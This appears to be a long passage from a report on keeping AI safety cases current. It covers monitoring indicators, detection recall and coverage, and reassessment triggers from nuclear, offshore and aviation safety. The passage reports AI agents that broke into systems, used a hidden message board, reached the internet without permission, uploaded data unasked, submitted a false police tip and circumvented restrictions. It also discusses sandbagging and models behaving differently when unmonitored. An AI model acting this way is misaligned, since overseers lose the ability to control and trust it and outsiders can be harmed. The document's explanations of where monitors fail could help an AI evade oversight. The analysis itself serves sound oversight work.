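Marlow decides that a false alarm should happen less than 1 per cent of the time. To find the chance of 10 or more actions, it adds up the probabilities of 0 to 9 and subtracts the total from 1:

```
Assumption just true (λ = 4):    1 − 0.992 = 0.008, or 0.8%
Rate three times higher (λ = 12): 1 − 0.242 = 0.758, or 76%
```

A limit of 9 would give a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time, so 10 is the lowest limit that meets Marlow's standard. A limit of 10 gives Marlow a 76 per cent chance of catching a tripled rate, but only a 28 per cent chance of catching a doubled one.

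These figures assume that the monitors flag every unauthorised action in the runs they examine. If the monitors flag only half, Marlow should expect to see 2 actions rather than 4, and has to recalculate the figures.

| | Monitors flag every case | Monitors flag half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions expected if the assumption is just true | 4 | 2 |
| Lowest limit with false alarms under 1% | 10 | 7 |
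| Flagged actions expected at triple the rate | 12 | 6 |
| Chance of catching the tripled rate | 76% | 39% |

If Marlow doesn't know that its monitors miss half the cases, it will keep the limit at 10 and have only about an 8 per cent chance of catching a tripled rate. The indicator will stay below the limit mainly because the monitoring is poor.

Marlow can improve its chances of catching a tripled rate by collecting more data. With 1.6 million runs and monitors that flag every case, the limit would be 27 and the chance would exceed 99 per cent, but the agent would have done four times as much work before anyone checked. Marlow could instead tolerate more false alarms. With fully reliable monitors, a limit of 7 would catch a tripled rate 95 per cent of the time but cause a false alarm in 11 per cent of checks. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if reopening the safety case takes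 a few days and a missed increase could be disastrous.

False alarms accumulate as a company adds indicators. An indicator with a 0.8 per cent chance of a false alarm at each monthly check will raise one about once in ten years. With twenty such independent indicators, at least one will raise a false alarm in about 15 per cent of months.

Counts below Marlow's limit are still evidence about the assumed rate. Nine unauthorised actions would not breach the limit, but that count is 6.6 times as probable if the true rate is triple the assumed rate than if the assumption is correct, so Marlow should lower its confidence in the assumption. The calculation treats the actions as independent, so it fails if, for instance, one faulty tool causes ten of them in an afternoon.

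### Conditions that end a safety case

A validity boundary is a condition under which the safety case stops applying, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Marlow's evidence comes from a particular model doing specific work. If Marlow replaces the model or gives the agent access to customers' data, that evidence may be of little use in judging the new risk, and waiting for an indicator to breach its limit would mean using customers to test whether the change is safe.

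Marlow's register entry might now look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent takes at most 1 unauthorised action per 100,000 runs. |
| Claims that depend on it | Sabotage is unlikely. Staff have time to investigate every alert. |
| What we would see if it were false | More unauthorised actions in the logs |
| Indicator and limit | 10 flagged actions in 400,000 monitored runs |
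| Known weakness | The limit assumes that monitors flag every case. |
| Owner | The head of agent monitoring, by name |
| The case lapses if | Marlow changes the model, widens the agent's access or stops monitoring, or six months pass. |

Strict boundaries take a lot of work to maintain because developers update models often, and each update could force a company to redo its safety case. Marlow might exempt "minor" updates, but then it has to define "minor" before there is a release date to meet. A company that uses another firm's model also needs the supplier to announce changes, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may not get this notice. Its safety case could then lapse without anyone at the company knowing.

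### What was missing from DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme shows how much a carefully written safety case can leave open. The company expected the argument to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues objected that this boundary was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They found no adequate account of three things:

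- Triggers for reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider deployment or new information about threats.
- A process for using evidence from operation, including near misses, to update the assessment of risk.
- Validity boundaries that specify the model version, the setting in which people use it and the level of capability at which the case stops holding.

DeepMind had recorded many defeaters itself. It noted that a model might act too fast for human overseers, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that its comparisons with human performance relied on very few people. But it did not estimate the resulting risks or explain why they were acceptable, so a reader could not tell how much worse any of them would have to get before the conclusion failed.

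Barrett and colleagues show how to turn a defeater into a validity boundary. To address commercial pressure on oversight, they suggest limiting the claim to a setting with specified oversight mechanisms. If the company doesn't put those mechanisms in place, the safety case doesn't apply. Someone can check this by looking at what the company has installed, without judging its motives.

The case also needed to define the limits of its tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same ability, which was noticing that the model had to change a configuration file to complete its task. Most of the tests covered a single session, but a deployed agent could learn more about its situation from its instructions, tools or a memory that lasts between sessions. The case could therefore have included a condition that it would lapse if DeepMind gave the model lasting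 memory, even without changing the model itself.

DeepMind has a reasonable defence. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, and a research paper doesn't need an expiry procedure. They also called the case unusually explicit compared with most public safety justifications, and a vaguer one would have been harder to criticise. Six reviewers spent about four person-months in total examining it.

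Google DeepMind's wider policy had a similar gap. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk, because the company regarded its capability levels for that risk as exploratory. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the four months ran from the safety case's publication in May, they had already ended by then.

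On April 17, 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to the framework, including one for stealth and situational awareness. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, a model that reaches such a level triggers a risk assessment and a decision about safeguards. This partly supplies the missing trigger for a jump in capability, but it doesn't cover near misses or decisions to use the same model in a riskier setting.

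### Events too rare or too well hidden to count

Marlow can count unauthorised actions because they happen occasionally and leave traces. Assumptions about catastrophic sabotage are harder to test. If an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, Marlow can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 400,000 clean runs, Marlow could say that the rate of sabotage was probably below 1 in 133,000. To show that it was below 1 in 10 million, Marlow would need 30 million clean runs and monitors that never missed a case.

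Barrett and colleagues say that engineers typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the same rule, that would take about three billion trials without a failure. They conclude that testing a system's behaviour alone cannot provide this level of assurance.

More data may not help detect hidden events, since an agent that conceals them perfectly leaves the same clean record as an honest one. For the same reason, tests of stealth will stop working once a model becomes stealthy enough.

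A company can instead look for indirect evidence. For example, it can test for the abilities a model would need to carry out a hidden plot, as DeepMind does with stealth and situational awareness. Clear success on such a test is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have underperformed on purpose or lacked the right tools.

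Milder misbehaviour is another possible warning sign, since it happens often enough to count. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when the system generating the scenarios was set up to provoke them. At 2 to 3 per cent, a thousand scenarios would produce 20 to 30 cases, enough to notice if the rate doubles in the next model. The paper also reports notably more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5.

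This evidence is weaker because the Gemini models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which usually made them behave more safely but occasionally made them misbehave. A company that uses mild misbehaviour as a warning of sabotage assumes that the two rise together. That assumption belongs in the register too, because a model could learn to avoid mild misbehaviour while keeping a dangerous goal.

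The company can also check whether its overseers would notice a hidden event, for example by planting known misbehaviour for the monitors to find. DeepMind's own tests give reason for caution about human oversight, since Barrett and colleagues report that models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35 to 56 per cent of cases. The outlook for automated monitoring is also worsening. The AI Security Institute reported on December 2, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. After such a report, a developer that relies on a clean record should recheck how much that record shows, even if its own indicators are all within their limits.

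If a company finds no useful indicator for an assumption, it should record that nothing it currently observes would overturn the assumption and give the entry an early expiry date. It should also rely less on that assumption. For example, if Marlow can't tell whether its agent would hide sabotage, it can keep the agent away from the systems where hidden sabotage would do the most damage.

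## Getting monitoring results to the people who maintain the case

Marlow's limit of 10 unauthorised actions has no effect unless the person who owns it hears about the actions. An action must pass through six steps before it can change the safety case. Software logs it, an automated monitor flags it, a filter selects flags for human review, someone reads the transcript, someone decides what kind of event it was, and the result goes to the owner of the assumption it affects.

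| Step | What can be lost | Sign that this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Activity that nobody recorded | The log holds fewer runs than the company's usage figures. |
| Automated flagging | Misbehaviour that looks harmless to the monitor | The monitor misses planted examples, or people report incidents that it passed. |
| Filtering | Real cases thrown out with the false alarms | A random sample of discarded flags contains real cases. |
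| Human reading | Cases that a hurried reader dismisses | The backlog grows, or two readers disagree about the same transcript. |
| Classification | New or worse behaviour filed as something known | A "known" category keeps growing, or its cases become more severe. |
| Delivery | Findings that stay with the team that made them | Incident records match no entry in the assumption register. |

A company may have several such paths. Anthropic's February 2026 report listed automated monitoring of its coding tool, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, reports from outside users and what its staff noticed in ordinary work. At OpenAI, according to AINews, a model reads the full record of each internal agent's session and assigns it a severity level within 30 minutes of the session ending. Possible anomalies go to the safety oversight and security response teams.

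The later steps depend on people, who can't keep up as easily. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide on each flagged exercise, and flaws appeared faster than staff could fix or remove them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Classification errors are harder to notice because somebody has already read the evidence and filed it. In May 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through a public wiki, two months before other agents used a hidden message board in the Hugging Face break-in. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment it had already documented. Outside researchers found the activity in public data, and OpenAI has not said when it first knew, according to The Next Web. Even if the classification was accurate, it only identifies a type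 of behaviour, so the owner of a safety case can't tell from it whether that behaviour is becoming more common or more dangerous. Marlow should add every instance of a known problem to the count for the relevant indicator.

OpenAI also had warnings about the Hugging Face agents themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. About a month later, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Whoever decides whether to stop a test needs to see earlier observations from other teams as well as the latest alert.

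OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example in which this process worked better. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. In a written safety case, the failures would also have been evidence against the assumption that testing would reveal any problem.

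### What a clean record proves

Suppose Marlow has found no sabotage in *N* runs. The 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/*N* on the rate of sabotage holds only if monitors examine every run and never miss a case. Let *c* be the coverage, the share of runs that monitors examine, and *r* the recall, the share of real cases in those runs that they flag. If a fraction *p* of all runs involve sabotage, each run has a chance of *p* × *c* × *r* of producing a detection. The chance that *N* independent runs produce none is:

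```
(1 − p × c × r)^N  ≈  e^(−N × p × c × r)
```

The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when *N* × *p* × *c* × *r* is about 3:

```
p ≈ 3 / (N × c × r)
```

For a million runs, 25 per cent coverage and 50 per cent recall, the limit is 3/125,000, or about 1 in 42,000. At that rate, a million runs would contain about 24 cases of sabotage, and Marlow would have a 5 per cent chance of detecting none of them. With perfect monitoring, the limit would be 3 cases in a million runs.

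A longer clean record lowers the limit on the rate but not the number of cases that could have gone unseen, which is 3/(*c* × *r*) however large *N* is. Ten million clean runs with the same monitoring are also compatible with about 24 unseen cases. If a single case could be disastrous, Marlow should pay more attention to this number than to the rate, and can reduce it only by improving coverage or recall.

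The formula must use the recall of the whole path. Suppose the monitor flags 50 per cent of real cases, the filter keeps 90 per cent of those, readers recognise 80 per cent of the ones they see, and staff correctly classify and deliver 90 per cent of the ones recognised. Only 32 per cent of real cases in the examined runs then reach the owner, and the number that could have gone unseen rises from 24 to 37.

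Estimates of recall are often rough. When Anthropic tried one kind of after-the-fact monitor on its three main break-ins, the monitor caught two. Even if those three were a fair sample of serious incidents, the true recall could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent.

Marlow could get a better estimate by planting 20 examples of misbehaviour in the examined runs and counting how many reach the owner. If 10 do, the true recall is probably between 27 and 73 per cent. At 27 per cent, about 44 cases could have gone unseen. Planted examples may also be easier to recognise than real ones, so even 27 per cent may be too high.

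Published figures seldom include everything a reader needs to calculate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring of Mythos Preview found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (single responses) and found no overtly malicious actions. To set an upper limit on the rate of overtly malicious actions, a reader would also need to know how many completions the monitors examined and what share of such actions they would have flagged.

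The choice of unit also matters, because an agent may produce a thousand completions in one long task. If 0.01 per cent of completions circumvented a restriction, independently of one another, nearly 10 per cent of such tasks would include at least one circumvention.

### Where nobody is looking

The formula assumes that misbehaviour is as common in the runs that monitors skip as in those they examine. This is reasonable if Marlow examines a random quarter of its runs, but not if it examines every run in one department and none in the others. Suppose the agent commits sabotage in 1 in 1,000 of the 750,000 unexamined runs and in none of the 250,000 examined ones. Monitors would find no sabotage, and the formula would allow for about 24 cases when there had been 750.

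This can happen even if the model isn't cunning. People can start using it in a new way before anyone has connected that use to the monitoring, and the company also knows least about how the model behaves in new uses. Anthropic overlooked evaluations in its security work in spring 2026, especially those in environments built by other firms. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. All four of its break-ins occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The limit would be even less reliable if a model could tell when it was being monitored and behaved worse when it was not.

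Marlow should therefore calculate a separate limit for each kind of use. Where coverage is zero, the formula divides by zero, which is correct because a clean record then sets no limit.

Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off their logging, so Anthropic had no record of what the filters would have caught.

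The lack of flags was itself a sign that the filters weren't working. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had sent during those months, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, or more than 100 a month. Working filters would presumably have flagged some of the same material. If a large body of traffic would normally produce a few false alarms, having no flags at all is suspicious, and a company can spot this by counting flags separately for each source.

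Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people test a model by trying to get harmful answers from it. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. At the 95 per cent confidence level, finding no clear misuse in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts is consistent with up to about 34 of them containing it. The reassurance about most of the flagged transcripts is therefore based on who wrote them, not on a review of their content.

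Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it said the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since corrected that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low". A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), specifies that the change applied to non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

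A six-month-old rating is worth correcting because later reports build on earlier ones. Without the correction, the next report might cite February's "very low" as evidence, much as American analysts built on old estimates of Iraq's weapons.

### Searching the old transcripts

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It saw signs of unexpected internet access the same day, stopped all such tests, and found the three break-ins the next day. Evidence of the earliest had been in the logs since April. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It could not have relied on the victims to report the break-ins, because neither of the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had detected anything.

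This first search covered 141,006 runs. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation that number included, and whether the company could affirm there had been no other incidents. The size of the search is reassuring only if readers know what it left out. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed the set with the fourth break-in, which staff found in August while preparing files for METR.

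The wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the earlier search. These transcripts included non-cybersecurity evaluations, training exercises and the logs of subagents, which are helpers an agent starts to do part of its task.

Because this search found all four known incidents again, its recall was probably at least 47 per cent. If recall was that low, up to about six more incidents of similar severity could remain in the searched transcripts. This estimate is pessimistic because it combines two worst-case limits, but it would be too low if unknown incidents are harder to find than the known ones.

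The September result also provided little information about milder misbehaviour. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the incidents it had found had minimal real-world impact, but they are still useful to the people who maintain its safety case, because minor incidents are often common enough to show a trend while serious ones are too rare.

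### How long the news takes

In one of the milder actions, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports, and published its account two days later.

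OpenAI's published cases also include long delays. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six reports the company released on September 16. In one, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services in October 2025 and January 2026 without asking the user. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If that timing is exact, OpenAI did not notice the October upload until mid-March at the earliest.

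| Event | Time until the company noticed or fixed it | Time from then to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, April 2026 | 3 to 4 months | 6 days |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Biological-weapons filters off for contractors, from May 2025 | 11 months | About 4 months |
| False tip to police, July 18, 2026 | At most 81 days | At least 2 days |
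| First upload in OpenAI's reports, October 2025 | Probably at least 4½ months | Probably at most 6 months |

In Anthropic's first three cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the problem. In April 2026, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had been using its models for unassigned work. It contained the problem within 90 minutes, but the contractors' access had been open for several weeks.

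Several of these discoveries began with another company's disclosure, a request for files or a tip, rather than with routine monitoring. This is a reason to doubt how much the routine monitoring was catching. But the usual delay is probably shorter than in the public cases, because an incident that monitors catch and stop within minutes is less likely to make the news.

OpenAI announced that it aims to report future incidents within 6 business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer, so the people most affected may wait longest for a full account. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. The targets apply only after someone has noticed and assessed an incident, so they could not have shortened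 the months OpenAI took to spot the October upload.

Two of OpenAI's other rules may help more with the earlier steps. Any employee can flag a suspected incident for review, and an employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. These rules let others reconsider a finding if the first reader dismisses or misclassifies it.

For a safety case, telling its owner about a serious finding in time matters more than disclosing it publicly in time. The owner needs to hear while the company can still restrict the model, even if victims, lawyers or security concerns delay publication. Faster publication would not have helped with Anthropic's January break-in, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to publish until August.

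Marlow should record when each event happened, when someone detected it, when someone classified it and when the owner heard about it. These dates will show which step is slow. If most of the delay is before detection, Marlow should improve its monitoring rather than ask staff to write reports faster.

### From the finding to the document

A company's safety staff may know about a problem that its safety case omits or understates. Anthropic checked for this in August by giving Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asking whether the draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's 24-minute review described the section it examined as candid and largely faithful to the record, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed,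 and criticized Anthropic for fully redacting an especially informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

This check takes little effort and can cover far more material than a human reviewer could read in the same time. One weakness is that a Claude model was assessing a report on Claude models, which the model acknowledged in its review. The check also can't find events that nobody logged. Anthropic said that with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address some of the criticisms in more detail, so a company should run such a check early enough to revise the report.

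More information can be lost between the company and the public. For its report on four companies' internal use of AI, METR saw non-public information about how they monitored their agents. The companies could redact that information or withdraw from the project without public notice. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its findings, but if the report doesn't criticize a particular company, readers can't take that as evidence that the company's monitoring worked.

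Inside Marlow, the owner of each assumption should regularly receive the number of flags, the number that staff dismissed and why, and current estimates of coverage and recall. Every incident record should name the assumption it bears on. If staff can't find an assumption that fits, the incident should go to whoever maintains the whole safety case, because it may have exposed a danger missing from the case.

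## Triggers for reassessment in aviation, nuclear and offshore safety

The owner of an assumption may receive a finding and still do nothing unless required to act on it. Older hazardous industries create that duty through four kinds of trigger: a scheduled date, a change to the system, an incident or a measurement that passes its limit, and new information that casts doubt on the analysis.

The table shows working rules of each kind from British offshore oil and gas, British nuclear power, and the US Department of Energy, whose contractors run government nuclear facilities.

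| Trigger | Who must act | By when | Operations meanwhile | Who may close the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar: offshore thorough review | The operator | At least every five years | Continue | The operator |
| Calendar: nuclear periodic safety review | The licensee | About every ten years | Continue, unless the review finds a serious problem | The regulator, which judges whether the review is adequate |
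| Change: offshore material change | The operator | At least three months beforehand | Continue under the existing safety case | The regulator |
| Breached limit: US nuclear facilities | The contractor | Within times fixed in advance | Restricted as the facility's safety requirements specify | The contractor, by restoring the limit; only the department can allow an exception |
| Event or new knowledge: US nuclear facilities | The contractor | Within days | Restricted as far as safety requires | The department, if the problem goes beyond the approved analysis |

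### Reviews on fixed dates

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator must thoroughly review its safety case within five years of the regulator first accepting it, and at least every five years after that. It must send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing each review. The regulator can also order a review early. According to *Thorough Reviews*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, it is most likely to do so if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation.

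The reviewers should systematically examine the case's basic assumptions, and HSE suggests including staff who neither run the installation nor maintain the safety case. But the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) states that the regulator "does not formally accept thorough reviews nor does it assess them". The regulator acknowledges the summary and may inspect how the operator did the work. An operator can therefore conclude that its assumptions are sound without anyone outside the company checking them.

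A standard condition in every British nuclear site licence, reproduced in *LC 15* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". ONR expects this every ten years, though the condition does not specify that interval. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022) explains that standards, scientific knowledge, staff and the plant's surroundings are all likely to change within a decade, and that equipment ages.

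The plant's manager normally leads the review, and the company submits it a year before ONR's decision is due. The company should complete the resulting improvements by the decision date where practicable, and otherwise usually within the following two years. If the review reveals a problem that significantly compromises safety, the company must act immediately, which may mean halting operations. ONR can order a further review, require improvements or shut the plant down.

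A false assumption could survive for the ten years between full reviews, so ONR also expects interim reviews every one to three years. These have to consider the combined effect of all modifications, incidents and organisational changes since the last review, which counters the habit of judging findings one at a time.

Reviews of this sort can change how a plant runs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when the graphite cores of ageing British reactors began to crack, the operator's revised safety case set new operating limits, and its acceptance depended on a revised inspection and monitoring programme. Engineers had expected the cracking, however, so this example provides little evidence of how well such reviews work when a problem is unexpected.

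### Changes that need permission first

An offshore operator that wants to make a "material change" must send the regulator a marked-up safety case at least three months beforehand, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. Under regulation 24 of the 2015 Regulations, the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. OEUK, the industry's trade association, takes this to mean that the operator cannot make the change itself before then.

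HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. Examples include new equipment, a new owner, a major change of contractor, and use of the installation beyond its original design life. The last three matter even though they may involve no physical change, because a safety case also rests on assumptions about who is in charge and how long the equipment will last.

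The operator decides whether a change is material, and if it decides that it is, it must submit the change to HSE and wait. HSE can challenge the operator's decision, but only if it finds out about the change. HSE issued this guidance because some operators still had difficulty telling which changes were material.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The Department of Energy's rule, 10 CFR 830.203, comes closest to dealing with the possibility that an assumption is false. It applies when a contractor "discovers or is made aware of" a potential inadequacy in a facility's safety analysis. FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces the contractor's four legal duties: make the facility safe, notify the department, determine how the problem affects the approved analysis, and submit an evaluation before lifting any restrictions. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide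 for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) adds time limits, which are recommendations:

1. The contractor takes at most seven days to investigate whether the analysis may be inadequate. If this is obvious at once, it declares the problem without delay.
2. It immediately puts the facility in a safe condition, for example by stopping some of the work, and notifies the department.
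3. Within another seven days, it determines whether an accident could be more likely or more harmful than the analysis allowed, or whether a new kind of accident is possible.
4. If so, it has up to 30 days to evaluate the safety of the situation. The restrictions stay in place until the department approves this evaluation.
5. If the problem will take longer to fix and there is a strong need to keep operating, the contractor can ask for temporary permission with a defined end. This should last no more than 12 months.

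The contractor has to act on a credible possibility of a problem. It may spend a few days checking a rumour, but it should not delay the declaration to work out how serious the problem is. To make speaking up less embarrassing, the guide says that a declaration does not imply wrongdoing. Failing to evaluate a possible problem properly, however, can count against the contractor.

Incidents start the same process, unless the analysis has already covered them. For example, an analysis may allow for a pump to fail through wear. If the pump instead fails because of a chemical reaction that nobody considered, the contractor has to declare a potential inadequacy, because the analysis covered the failure but not its cause. Checking causes in this way would also help AI companies that file incidents under known types of misbehaviour.

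Breached limits are a simpler trigger for reassessment. Each facility has technical safety requirements, which typically set in advance how long important equipment may be out of service and what must happen if it is. The contractor cannot grant itself an exception to these requirements.

The rule has weaknesses. The contractor chooses the initial restrictions, and although the department can order stricter ones, it may not know enough to do so in the first few days. The department is also the customer, so the restrictions delay its own work. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that the department had cut more than 750 pages from its internal nuclear safety and security orders, leaving about a third, without telling the public. Those orders are separate from this rule, but the cuts show that a regulator with its own projects to finish may loosen its requirements.

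### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would typically react within four seconds if it did so by mistake, according to Fortune (2020). But in a simulator test in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that the company told its airline customers or the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the test.

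Boeing did not reconsider when the test gave it new knowledge about a central assumption, or when it changed the system itself. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it much greater control over the aircraft, but did not repeat its earlier analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

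Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The trigger worked in the sense that Boeing and the FAA responded within days, warning pilots in early November. But the warnings could prevent another crash only if pilots recognised the problem and reacted correctly, and the crash had just cast doubt on whether they would.

In December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the warnings in place. The committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Good Morning America gives about 45. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In November, a Boeing official had told a pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks.

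A rough calculation shows why this could have seemed tolerable. If all 4,800 planned aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 300 aircraft were in service that winter, so on those figures the chance of a second crash in the 19 weeks after the first was about 1 per cent.

But the FAA had also assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly, and its estimate rises in proportion to that failure rate. If one pilot in four would fail, the chance of a crash in those 19 weeks was about 25 per cent. There was already evidence for a higher rate. Two crews were known to have faced the fault in service, on consecutive flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The first crew recovered and the second crashed. One failure in two is about 19 times as likely if a quarter of crews fail as if one in 100 does.

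Boeing and the FAA also examined how they had certified MCAS, but concentrated on whether anyone had broken the rules. In a presentation to the FAA on December 17, Boeing acknowledged that it had not analysed the effect of false data from one of the sensors MCAS relied on. It had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded, perhaps correctly, that none of this violated the certification process, and the FAA agreed early in 2019, but the aircraft was still unsafe.

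JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so. The crews in both 737 MAX crashes had faced several alarms at once, and the chairman of the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, said that they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

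Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that what the agency learned about MCAS after the first crash had raised no serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. He was reassured by the assumption that pilots would intervene, even though the evidence bore on that assumption.

A rule like the Department of Energy's might not have prevented the second crash. Boeing could have proposed the pilot warnings as its interim restriction, and the FAA could have accepted them. The rule would have helped only if someone had asked whether the restriction would still work if the assumption were false.

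### RAF Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 had a safety case that BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the engineering firm QinetiQ had worked on between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the fire probably started when fuel reached a hot-air duct soon after the aircraft refuelled in flight.

The danger had developed through a series of modifications. The original design included a hot duct close to fuel tanks. Engineers extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added a permanent in-flight refuelling system in 1989. Each modification was an occasion to reconsider the risk of fire. The 1989 change also weakens the argument that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, since aircraft with all these features had been flying for only about 17.

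Preparing the safety case was supposed to uncover such dangers. But Haddon-Cave found that when BAE Systems presented its work as complete, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was among the open ones. The ministry and QinetiQ did not press the company on the unfinished work, and the ministry later closed that hazard without a proper analysis.

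In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod, XV227, and damaged nearby parts of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted people to the danger of hot ducts near fuel. The RAF investigated the incident and took some precautions with the duct, but nobody used it to question the safety case as a whole.

Boeing and the FAA faced a difficult judgement about how long to tolerate a known danger, but on the Nimrod nobody with authority had recognised that there was a judgement to make. Because people already believed the aircraft was safe, the safety case seemed like a formality, and its unfinished work did not alarm those who accepted it.

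### Rules that changed operations and rules that produced paper

The British reactors received new operating limits, but the 737 MAX received only a warning notice and the Nimrod only a document. Differences in how people responded to the triggers help explain these outcomes, though three cases from different industries cannot prove that explanation.

Most importantly, a restriction needs to start before the analysis is finished and still work if the doubtful assumption is false. The FAA acted before finishing its analysis, but its warnings would not work if the assumption was false. Restrictions also need to last until someone other than the safety case's author agrees to lift them. ONR could refuse to accept the reactors' safety case and stop them from running. The ministry and its adviser could also have refused to accept the Nimrod's safety case but did not, so the power to refuse is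 not enough unless someone is willing to read the safety case critically.

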